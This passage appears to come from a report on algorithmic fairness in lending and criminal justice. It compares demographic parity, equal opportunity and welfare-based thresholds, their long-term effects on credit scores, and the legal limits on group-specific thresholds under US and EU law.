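If a default lowered a borrower's score by 200 points instead of 150, the borrower would need a 73% chance of repaying to benefit. The assumption would then fail, because the lender breaks even at 70%. With a threshold of 0.6, group B's average score would fall by 3.25 points.

### Which criterion is riskier?

Demographic parity is most likely to harm a small group. When most applicants belong to the larger group, the lender loses little by lending too much to the smaller one, so it raises the smaller group's selection rate almost to the larger group's original rate. If lending at that original rate would lower the smaller group's average score, demographic parity lowers the score whenever the group is small enough.

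Equal opportunity can cause the same harm, though the risk is often lower. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one group's is shifted lower, then under mild conditions there are group sizes at which demographic parity causes decline and equal opportunity causes improvement. They also found cases of the reverse, so neither criterion is always safer.

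Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose this group has 100 people, 40 with a 0.9 chance of repaying and 60 with a 0.1 chance. The other group has 200 people, 120 with a 0.75 chance and 80 with a 0.65 chance. The most profitable policy approves 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the other, but it approves 86% of the repayers in the disadvantaged group and 63% of those in the other. The cheapest way to equalize these repayer approval rates is to reject about ten of the disadvantaged group's 40 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying.

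Liu and colleagues tested the criteria on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with black people making up 18% of the population and white people 82%. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximization had similar effects, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, no policy lowered the average score. The lender then needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, instead of 80%, so its thresholds start much further from the point where loans begin to harm borrowers.

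The simulation shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. The changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, not measurements from borrowers. Because the data count defaults on any account, the simulation may also overstate the danger. The model also leaves out the benefit of what a loan pays for, such as a car or a course. Lending more to a group is less likely to harm its members if the lender has underestimated how often they repay. If the people in group B who score 0.6 repaid 70% of the time, they would gain 7.5 points on average instead of losing 15.

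### When both groups lose

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, count every approval as a benefit and ask who gains when a fairness requirement becomes stricter. They study support vector machines, models that separate approved from rejected people with a straight boundary. If the requirement affects the model's decisions, tightening it always leaves the decision-maker worse off. But there is always a way to tighten it that gives neither group more approvals, and in some cases both groups get fewer.

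Group-specific thresholds are less prone to this. If the lender can choose any selection rate, there is always a most profitable common rate between the groups' original rates, so at least one group keeps or gains loans. This is no longer guaranteed when the score is coarse. In the worked example, the only common selection rates above zero without a lottery are 30%, 80% and 100%. If the lender originally selected 60% of one group and 50% of the other, moving to 30% would reduce loans to both.

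*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also finds that maximizing welfare under a fairness constraint can harm both groups. In its method, the decision-maker instead starts by identifying the policies under which neither group can gain unless the other loses, then picks the fairest of these.

A fairness criterion can also direct help to the wrong group. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, point out that demographic parity equalizes welfare only if every loan is worth the same to every borrower. Equal opportunity is based on the assumption that a loan benefits only those who repay. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, but a loan is worth twice as much to people in B because they have no other source of credit. Group A is worse off on average, and the lender would widen the gap if it achieved parity by approving fewer people in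 A. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind does help the disadvantaged group if the regulator identifies that group correctly.

Lenders may also respond to fairness requirements in ways that hurt everyone. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Fu and colleagues that these requirements can weaken a firm's incentive to invest in accurate models, which can leave even the protected group worse off.

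### Effects on the next round of applicants

If loans change people's prospects, they also change the lender's future applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer policy that costs the lender money today could be better for everyone once applicants return. They extend the model of Liu and colleagues by letting rejection lower a person's score. The lender then applies the same thresholds to the changed scores.

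Their main result concerns "Rawlsian" fairness, a measure of how the worse-off group fares under a policy, named after the philosopher John Rawls. A lender that pursues it never raises a group's threshold, so it avoids levelling down. If lending to a disadvantaged applicant at break-even makes that person, on average, a better prospect for the lender than rejection would, then a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could choose a fairer policy that does at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on at least one. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, a loan at break-even costs nothing on average. Borrowers who repay return as profitable customers, and the lender can turn away those who defaulted.

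If fairness instead means a small gap between groups, the lender may also reject more people from the advantaged group and lose the profit from lending to them. In simulations with the same credit scores, the lender earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. Repayment added 75 points, default subtracted 150 and rejection subtracted 50. Under Rawlsian fairness, the threshold for white applicants stayed near 600. When the aim was to close the gap, that threshold rose to 700, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

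The simulations also varied the benefit of repayment. The fairness weight runs from 0, where only the lender's result counts, to 1, where only fairness counts.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer policy beat | Threshold for black applicants at the lowest unbeaten weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

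The profit-maximizing threshold for black applicants was about 655, so even the smallest benefit justified a noticeable reduction.

One of the model's most important assumptions is that a higher score reflects a real improvement in someone's ability to repay. If repayment only improves their record, the lender gains much less.

The comparison also leaves out the lender's results from the first round, before scores change. Suppose the lender in the worked example approves 100 applicants with a 65% chance of repaying and loses $5,000. If repayment raises a borrower's chance by 10 percentage points, 65 people return with a 75% chance, and lending to them earns $3,250. The lower threshold looks better in the second round, but the lender is $1,750 worse off over both rounds. With applicants at 69%, it would lose $1,000 in the first round and earn $6,210 in the second. The argument is therefore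 strongest for small reductions in the threshold.

If a rejection lowered an applicant's score by 50 points, a loan would be better for the score than a refusal whenever the chance of repayment was above 44%, instead of 67%. This would reverse the earlier conclusion about the two equal-selection policies. Group B's average score would fall by 1.75 points with 80% selection and by 23.75 points with 30% selection. But Liu and colleagues note that, in reality, a refused application lowers a credit score only slightly compared with a default.

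A lender that measures success by accuracy can appear to gain when borrowers are harmed. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As fairness received more weight, black applicants became less likely to repay on average, yet accuracy improved because later rejections were more often correct. Rejecting someone with a 45% chance of repaying is a mistake 45% of the time, but if that person borrows, defaults and drops to 20%, a later rejection is a mistake only 20% of the time. A lender that counted only gains and losses on its loans saw no such improvement.

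### The effort needed to get approved

Rejected applicants can often apply again, and Fang and colleagues study how much effort they would need to succeed. Effort here is the smallest change in features such as income, debt and credit score that would get someone approved, with harder changes counting for more. Approval rates can be equal even when one rejected applicant needs another $200 of income and a similar applicant needs $400.

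The data cover 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Men and women had almost the same credit scores on average, and about 93% of each repaid without a serious delinquency. Even when a model approved both sexes at nearly equal rates, the rejected women needed more effort on average than the rejected men to get approved. Retraining the model to equalize effort cut the gap by more than half with little change in predictive performance. In another version, the measure of effort allowed for knock-on effects, such as higher income reducing a person's debt ratio. Retraining then cut the gap by more than 90%, but predictions became less accurate and expected losses rose.

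The evidence is preliminary. All of these people received mortgages, so the "rejected" applicants are borrowers the model would have turned down. The gap between men's and women's effort varied a lot across five runs, and the results depend on how difficult the researchers assume each change is. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that an effort gap isn't necessarily unfair, because one group's rejected applicants may be riskier.

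The steps calculated to get an applicant approved may not be realistic either. One applicant in the study earned $92,000, had a credit score of 662 and wanted to borrow $205,000. All five suggested plans required a co-borrower, a higher credit score and $7,000 to $99,000 in extra income.

Equalizing effort can also involve levelling down. In the worked example, a simple measure of effort is the gap, in percentage points, between a rejected applicant's score and the threshold.

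| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Average effort in A | Average effort in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 points | 20 points |

The stricter policy equalizes both selection and effort, but rejected applicants in both groups must improve more to be accepted. The mortgage study may have had a similar result, since Fang and colleagues suggest that the simpler version of their method rejected some borderline borrowers whom the ordinary model would have approved.

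They argue that post-processing can't reduce effort gaps because it doesn't move the model's boundary. That is true of methods that only overturn individual decisions, but group-specific thresholds change the score that each group's members must reach. Here, the thresholds remove a 5-point gap without helping anyone.

### Counting borrowers' welfare directly

A decision-maker can also include borrowers' gains and losses in the calculation. Rolf and colleagues study policies that approve anyone for whom a weighted sum of profit and welfare is positive. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth g dollars to the borrower, that a default costs the borrower l dollars, and that the decision-maker values each dollar to the borrower at w dollars of profit. With G and L for the lender's own gain and loss, the best threshold is

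(L + wl) / (G + L + w(g + l)).

This threshold lies between the lender's break-even point and the borrower's. In the worked example, where w equals 1, it depends heavily on how loans affect borrowers.

| Borrower's gain from a repaid loan | Borrower's loss from a default | Best threshold | Lowest score approved | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $800 | 75% | 0.8 | 900 |
| $200 | $400 | 69% | 0.7 | 1,300 |
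| $600 | $100 | 47% | 0.5 | 2,000 |

Counting borrowers' welfare can therefore justify making fewer loans or many more. With the middle row's values, the best policy is a shared threshold of 0.7. It earns the same $130,000 as thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B and benefits 200 more borrowers in group A, but its selection gap is 20 points wider.

The threshold is the same for both groups in each row because a loan is worth the same in both. If a repaid loan were worth $600 in group B and $200 in group A, and a default cost the borrower $400 in either, the best thresholds would be 55% for B and 69% for A. The lender would then approve everyone in B who scores 0.6 or more and everyone in A who scores 0.7 or more. This is the policy that selects 80% of each group, but the lender would choose it because loans help people in group B more, not because the selection rates are equal.

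Liu and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the lender decides how much profit it will give up and then raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it can within that limit. With the original changes of 75 and 150 points, this lender would set group B's threshold at 0.7 and give up no profit. It would not lower the threshold to 0.6, however much profit it was willing to give up.

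Both approaches require an estimate of how loans affect people, which is harder to get than a repayment record. Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss from using inaccurate scores is at most the weighted sum of the average errors in predicted profit and predicted welfare, so measuring welfare well matters more when a decision-maker gives it more weight. Even imperfect measures may be useful where profit and welfare conflict only mildly. In data on about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, Rolf and colleagues found that giving some weight to quality could raise average quality substantially while barely reducing engagement.

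## Is it fair and lawful to hold groups to different thresholds?

A threshold policy can leave both groups better off and still treat two similar people differently. With thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B, the lender in the worked example declines 100 people in group A who have a 60% chance of repaying but approves 300 people in group B who have the same chance. Critics consider this unfair to the 100, and in many settings it is also illegal. The moral and legal objections overlap less than they seem to, because the moral objection is to treating people with equal risk differently, while the law mostly concerns the use of group membership.

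### The equal-standards objection

The moral objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who pose the same risk should get the same decision, whichever group they belong to.
2. If a score is calibrated within groups, people with the same score pose the same risk, so group-specific thresholds give some of them different decisions.
3. Group-specific thresholds on such a score are therefore unfair.

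Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply this reasoning to bail. Suppose a court detains black defendants whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%. A white defendant with a 15% risk is jailed, while a black defendant with the same risk is released. They don't claim to know which policy is best overall, but they regard a common standard as an important kind of equality.

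A common standard can produce very unequal error rates, as it did in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer this objection by arguing that a group's error rate depends on its whole distribution of risk as well as on the standard. They imagine prosecutors starting to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. Suppose a court has 800 black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, and it detains 200 of them, or 25%. Prosecutors then bring in another 200 such defendants, all low-risk, and the court releases them. The error rate falls to 200 in 1,000, or 20%, although the court has treated nobody more leniently and the new policy has arguably harmed black people.

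Worse predictions can also equalize error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for black defendants, lumped more and more high-risk and low-risk people together, and gave everyone in each lump its average score. The gap in false positive rates closed only when the scores were barely better than guessing. At that point, a randomly chosen reoffender outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%, and which black defendants stayed in jail depended largely on chance.

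A lenient threshold may not help the group it favors. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so when a court releases more high-risk defendants from one community, that community suffers most of the resulting crime.

### Replies to the objection

The second premise is false if the score is not calibrated, as with COMPAS's scores for women. The equal-standards argument then supports group-specific thresholds.

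A calibrated score can also measure risk less well for one group than for another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses previous arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. With a shared threshold of 30%, only black defendants go to jail, even though the scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same cut-off. Two people's risks are therefore "the same" only given the information that someone chose to use. As explained earlier, the remedy is better information, not a different threshold. Until someone collects that information, though, the people whose risk the score measures badly suffer the consequences.

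Past injustice is a problem for the first premise. If discrimination left a group with less wealth, and less wealth makes repayment harder, a lender that considers only current risk prolongs the harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helps to explain differences in reoffending, but argue that an algorithm isn't unfair because it measures those differences accurately. Even if they are right about the score, it remains open whether a lender should consider only risk. They also allow that different standards may be justified when decisions have wider effects. For example, easier credit for one group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body may benefit everyone at a university. They cite a theoretical model by Hu and Chen in which group-specific hiring standards encourage an under-represented group to invest in training, until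 the separate standards are no longer needed.

These arguments hold only if the thresholds help, and the previous section gave several cases in which they don't. It also matters who is made worse off. A university with a fixed number of places can favor one group only by turning away other applicants, who may have had no part in the injustice.

Finally, a shared threshold also distributes errors, and someone chooses where to set it. In the worked example, shared thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 earn the same profit, but the higher one leaves group B further behind group A in relative terms. A lender that picks 0.8 can't defend that choice by saying that everyone faced the same rule. Still, this shows only that a shared threshold needs justification too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping one standard, such as collecting more data, detaining fewer people of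 every race, or replacing jail with supervision so that mistakes do less damage.

The objection is therefore most persuasive when the score is calibrated and similarly informative for both groups, and the decision mainly affects the person being scored. Few real uses of scores clearly meet all these conditions.

### American law on jobs and public bodies

Employment law contains the most explicit ban. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the US Employment Service, which had been reporting aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group. A cutoff on those percentiles amounts to a separate threshold for each group.

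Section 106 has no exception for an employer trying to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The employer can change the test or move the cut-off for everyone, but it can't use one cut-off for men and another for women. Lawyers may dispute whether a machine-learning score counts as a "test", but the general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex applies either way.

Courts and other public bodies must also comply with the Constitution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific detention thresholds to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of judicial review. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel cited race-conscious college admissions as a permitted exception, but the Supreme Court largely ended that exception in 2023 in cases against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Judges review distinctions by sex less strictly. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted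 a risk tool's use of sex because it made the tool more accurate, but the court did not rule on whether this violated equal protection.

### American law on credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 now forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. Treating applicants differently on one of these grounds is called disparate treatment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistical credit score to use age, but no other protected characteristic, and only if age doesn't count against elderly applicants. A lender that set different thresholds by race or sex would almost certainly break the law, even if it meant to help a disadvantaged group. Lenders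 may favor elderly applicants, defined as those aged 62 or over. A lower threshold for people under 25 would be much harder to defend, because elderly applicants would then face a stricter standard.

Most consumer lenders don't know which group an applicant belongs to. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, while a separate law requires mortgage lenders to record both. Other lenders are allowed to ask in order to test themselves for discrimination, but they rarely do. Many instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates can reveal a disparity across thousands of loans, but they are a poor basis for choosing an individual applicant's threshold.

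The act makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise go without credit and can require participants to share a protected characteristic. A for-profit lender could previously run one for a group that probably wouldn't get credit under its usual standards, or would get worse terms. Since July 21, 2026, for-profit programs have not been allowed to use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still use other protected characteristics, such as religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Neither restriction applies to programs run by nonprofits or authorized by federal or state law. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that for-profit programs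 have become practically impossible. The CFPB notes that few existed before the change.

The same amendments also removed the disparate impact doctrine from Regulation B. The doctrine covers neutral rules, such as a shared threshold, that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to avoid relying on it as far as possible. The CFPB now maintains that the credit act never authorized the doctrine, because the act's text, unlike that of some other civil rights laws, does not mention the effects of a practice. Regulators in the 1970s had relied instead on congressional reports, which said courts could consider effects.

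The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in May, argues that the change contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the final brief is due on January 12, 2027. Lower courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the act since the 1980s, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the act allows them. The doctrine still applies to employment and housing, including mortgages, under other federal statutes, and some states have their own versions.

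Disparate impact doctrine gave lenders a reason to narrow gaps between groups, but disparate treatment doctrine barred the most direct way to do so, which is to set different thresholds for different groups. The 2026 amendments weaken the reason to narrow gaps but do not relax the ban on group-specific thresholds.

### European Union law

EU law uses a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Directives from 2000 and 2004 apply these definitions to race and sex in the supply of goods and services, which includes loans. A rejected applicant who would have received a loan under the other group's threshold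 has a strong claim of direct discrimination. A lender generally can't justify such discrimination by its good intentions or profits.

Accurate statistics are not necessarily a defense either. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the data supported it. In 2018 Finland's anti-discrimination tribunal prohibited a credit company from scoring applicants by sex, first language, age and place of residence. A European lender that adjusted its thresholds by sex only to correct a miscalibrated score would therefore take a legal risk, even though it would satisfy the equal-standards argument.

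The main exception is positive action, which means measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. The directives allow member states to adopt these measures, so a private lender would probably need support from national law. The court has limited positive action, mainly in cases about hiring women for public jobs. In 1995 it rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women, in 1997 it accepted a preference that allowed individual assessment, and in 2000 it rejected a rule that favored less qualified candidates. A fixed lower threshold resembles the rejected rules because it automatically favors people with lower scores, though courts might treat lending differently from hiring.

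The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets their developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They can do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit a one-time test for bias much better than a threshold policy, which requires knowing each new applicant's group. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, but equality law still covers them.

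In November 2025 the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to move this permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The proposal would also delay the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Developers should check the current text before relying on the permission. The existing and proposed versions both concern the use of data to address bias, and neither allows a lender to decide similar applications differently by ethnicity.

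### Less discriminatory alternatives

Disparate impact cases in the United States have three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group, the defendant shows that it serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less disparity. Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

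Most points on a frontier of threshold policies use different thresholds for each group, so an employer or lender can't lawfully adopt them as less discriminatory alternatives. Suppose the lender in the worked example now uses a threshold of 0.8 for everyone. Lowering it to 0.7 for group B alone would reduce the disparity without reducing profit, but it involves disparate treatment. Lowering it to 0.7 for everyone is lawful and doesn't reduce profit either, but whether it is less discriminatory depends on the measure. Group B's selection rate rises from 50% to 62.5% of group A's, but the gap between the two rates, which is the measure Laufer and colleagues use, stays at 30 percentage points. The frontier is still useful as a benchmark, since it shows how much disparity a better shared rule or a better model might remove at a given profit.

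A court also has to decide which data to use. Suppose a firm tests two models that look equally fair and picks one at random, and data from real applicants later show that the other would have had a smaller gap between groups. Laufer and colleagues argue that data from before deployment are the better guide to whether the firm did something wrong, because it couldn't have known about the later applicants. It makes sense to use all the data when the aim is to improve future decisions.

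Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory rule. They also prove that determining whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Firms may therefore object that the search is too difficult, but this objection is weak if the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better. It is weaker still for shared thresholds on an existing score, because a firm can try them one by one.

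*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) turns the question into a statistical test. The test assumes that the existing algorithm is on the frontier, meaning that no alternative could improve fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening one of the others. A plaintiff would need enough evidence to reject that assumption, and a small sample could leave a real alternative undetected.

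How much worse an alternative may perform is unsettled. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some courts have required employment alternatives to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested "comparably effective". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three working standards: performance within one or two percentage points of the original, performance within its margin of error, or performance better than an earlier version of the firm's own system.

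Small differences in tolerance can matter a great deal because the first steps towards equality cost little. In the earlier example of two groups with a 20-point gap, halving the gap cost $1,250. If that lender earned $130,000, a 1% tolerance would allow the change, but a requirement that profit stay exactly the same would rule it out. Using group-specific thresholds to do this would not be lawful in the United States, but a lender searching for a better model also has to choose a tolerance.

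Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about what lenders do in practice. Most lenders' main method was to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. Other modeling teams refused to accept any loss of performance. One participant pointed out that some firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet would not accept a similar decline to reduce a disparity.

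Regulatory examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one institution told the researchers that it wouldn't carry out the review at all without the legal risk. If that attitude is common, lenders may search less now that the CFPB has abandoned disparate impact, at least outside mortgages.

### Do workarounds escape the objection?

A lender could set thresholds by neighborhood instead of by race, as in the Philadelphia study of lower-income areas. Income is not a protected characteristic under the federal credit act, and another federal law already encourages banks to serve poorer neighborhoods. A lender that aims to help poorer areas therefore faces less legal risk than one that picks neighborhoods for their racial composition. The amended Regulation B still forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics with the intent to advantage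 or disadvantage people on that basis, even if the lender means to help a disadvantaged group.

The European Court of Justice took a similar view in 2015, in a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court held that a policy applied to a whole neighborhood can be direct discrimination if the reason for it is the ethnicity of most residents.

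Neighborhood thresholds don't remove the moral objection either. If the score is calibrated in both areas, two equally risky applicants get different decisions because of their addresses. Neighborhood thresholds are also an inefficient way to close a gap in approval rates between races. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 200 people in A and 600 in B live in poorer areas. If a lender approves an extra 10% of applicants in those areas, it makes 80 more loans, 60 to group B and 20 to group A, which closes the gap by 4 points. With group-specific thresholds, it would need only 40 more loans, all to group B. Using the earlier approximation, with a density of 2 and a starting threshold at break-even, the neighborhood policy costs $2,000 and the group-specific policy costs $400. People in group B who live elsewhere don't benefit from the neighborhood policy.

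Lenders can better justify thresholds based on how complete an applicant's credit history is. Completeness describes the evidence about an applicant, and a score may understate how often people with short histories repay. If it does, a lower threshold corrects the score and holds everyone to the same standard. But if the score is already calibrated for these applicants, the lower threshold favors them over equally risky people with longer histories. The lender could still defend a limited number of such loans as a way to learn who repays.

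Another option is to use group data only while building the model. The finished model then gives identical applications the same decision, but it may give different decisions to applicants who pose the same risk. As the example of the long-haired job candidates showed, such a model can approximate group-specific thresholds by scoring applicants higher for irrelevant features, which is arguably less fair to individuals than using the thresholds openly.

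Many American lenders avoid even this use of group data. Black and colleagues found that lenders often keep the data from the people who build models, who may learn only that a model failed its fairness test, not why. One institution let its modelers get an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could do so, because 150 runs might indirectly reveal the demographic information. Engineers complained that such barriers made it hard to fix the problems the tests found.

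Choosing the least unequal of several equally accurate models raises fewer moral difficulties than setting different thresholds for different groups. Each model is an honest attempt to predict risk, and everyone faces the same threshold, so the lender never knowingly holds two equally risky people to different standards. Whether the choice is lawful may depend on timing. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to all races. By analogy, a firm is probably safer comparing models before it deploys one than changing the results after it has seen who passed.
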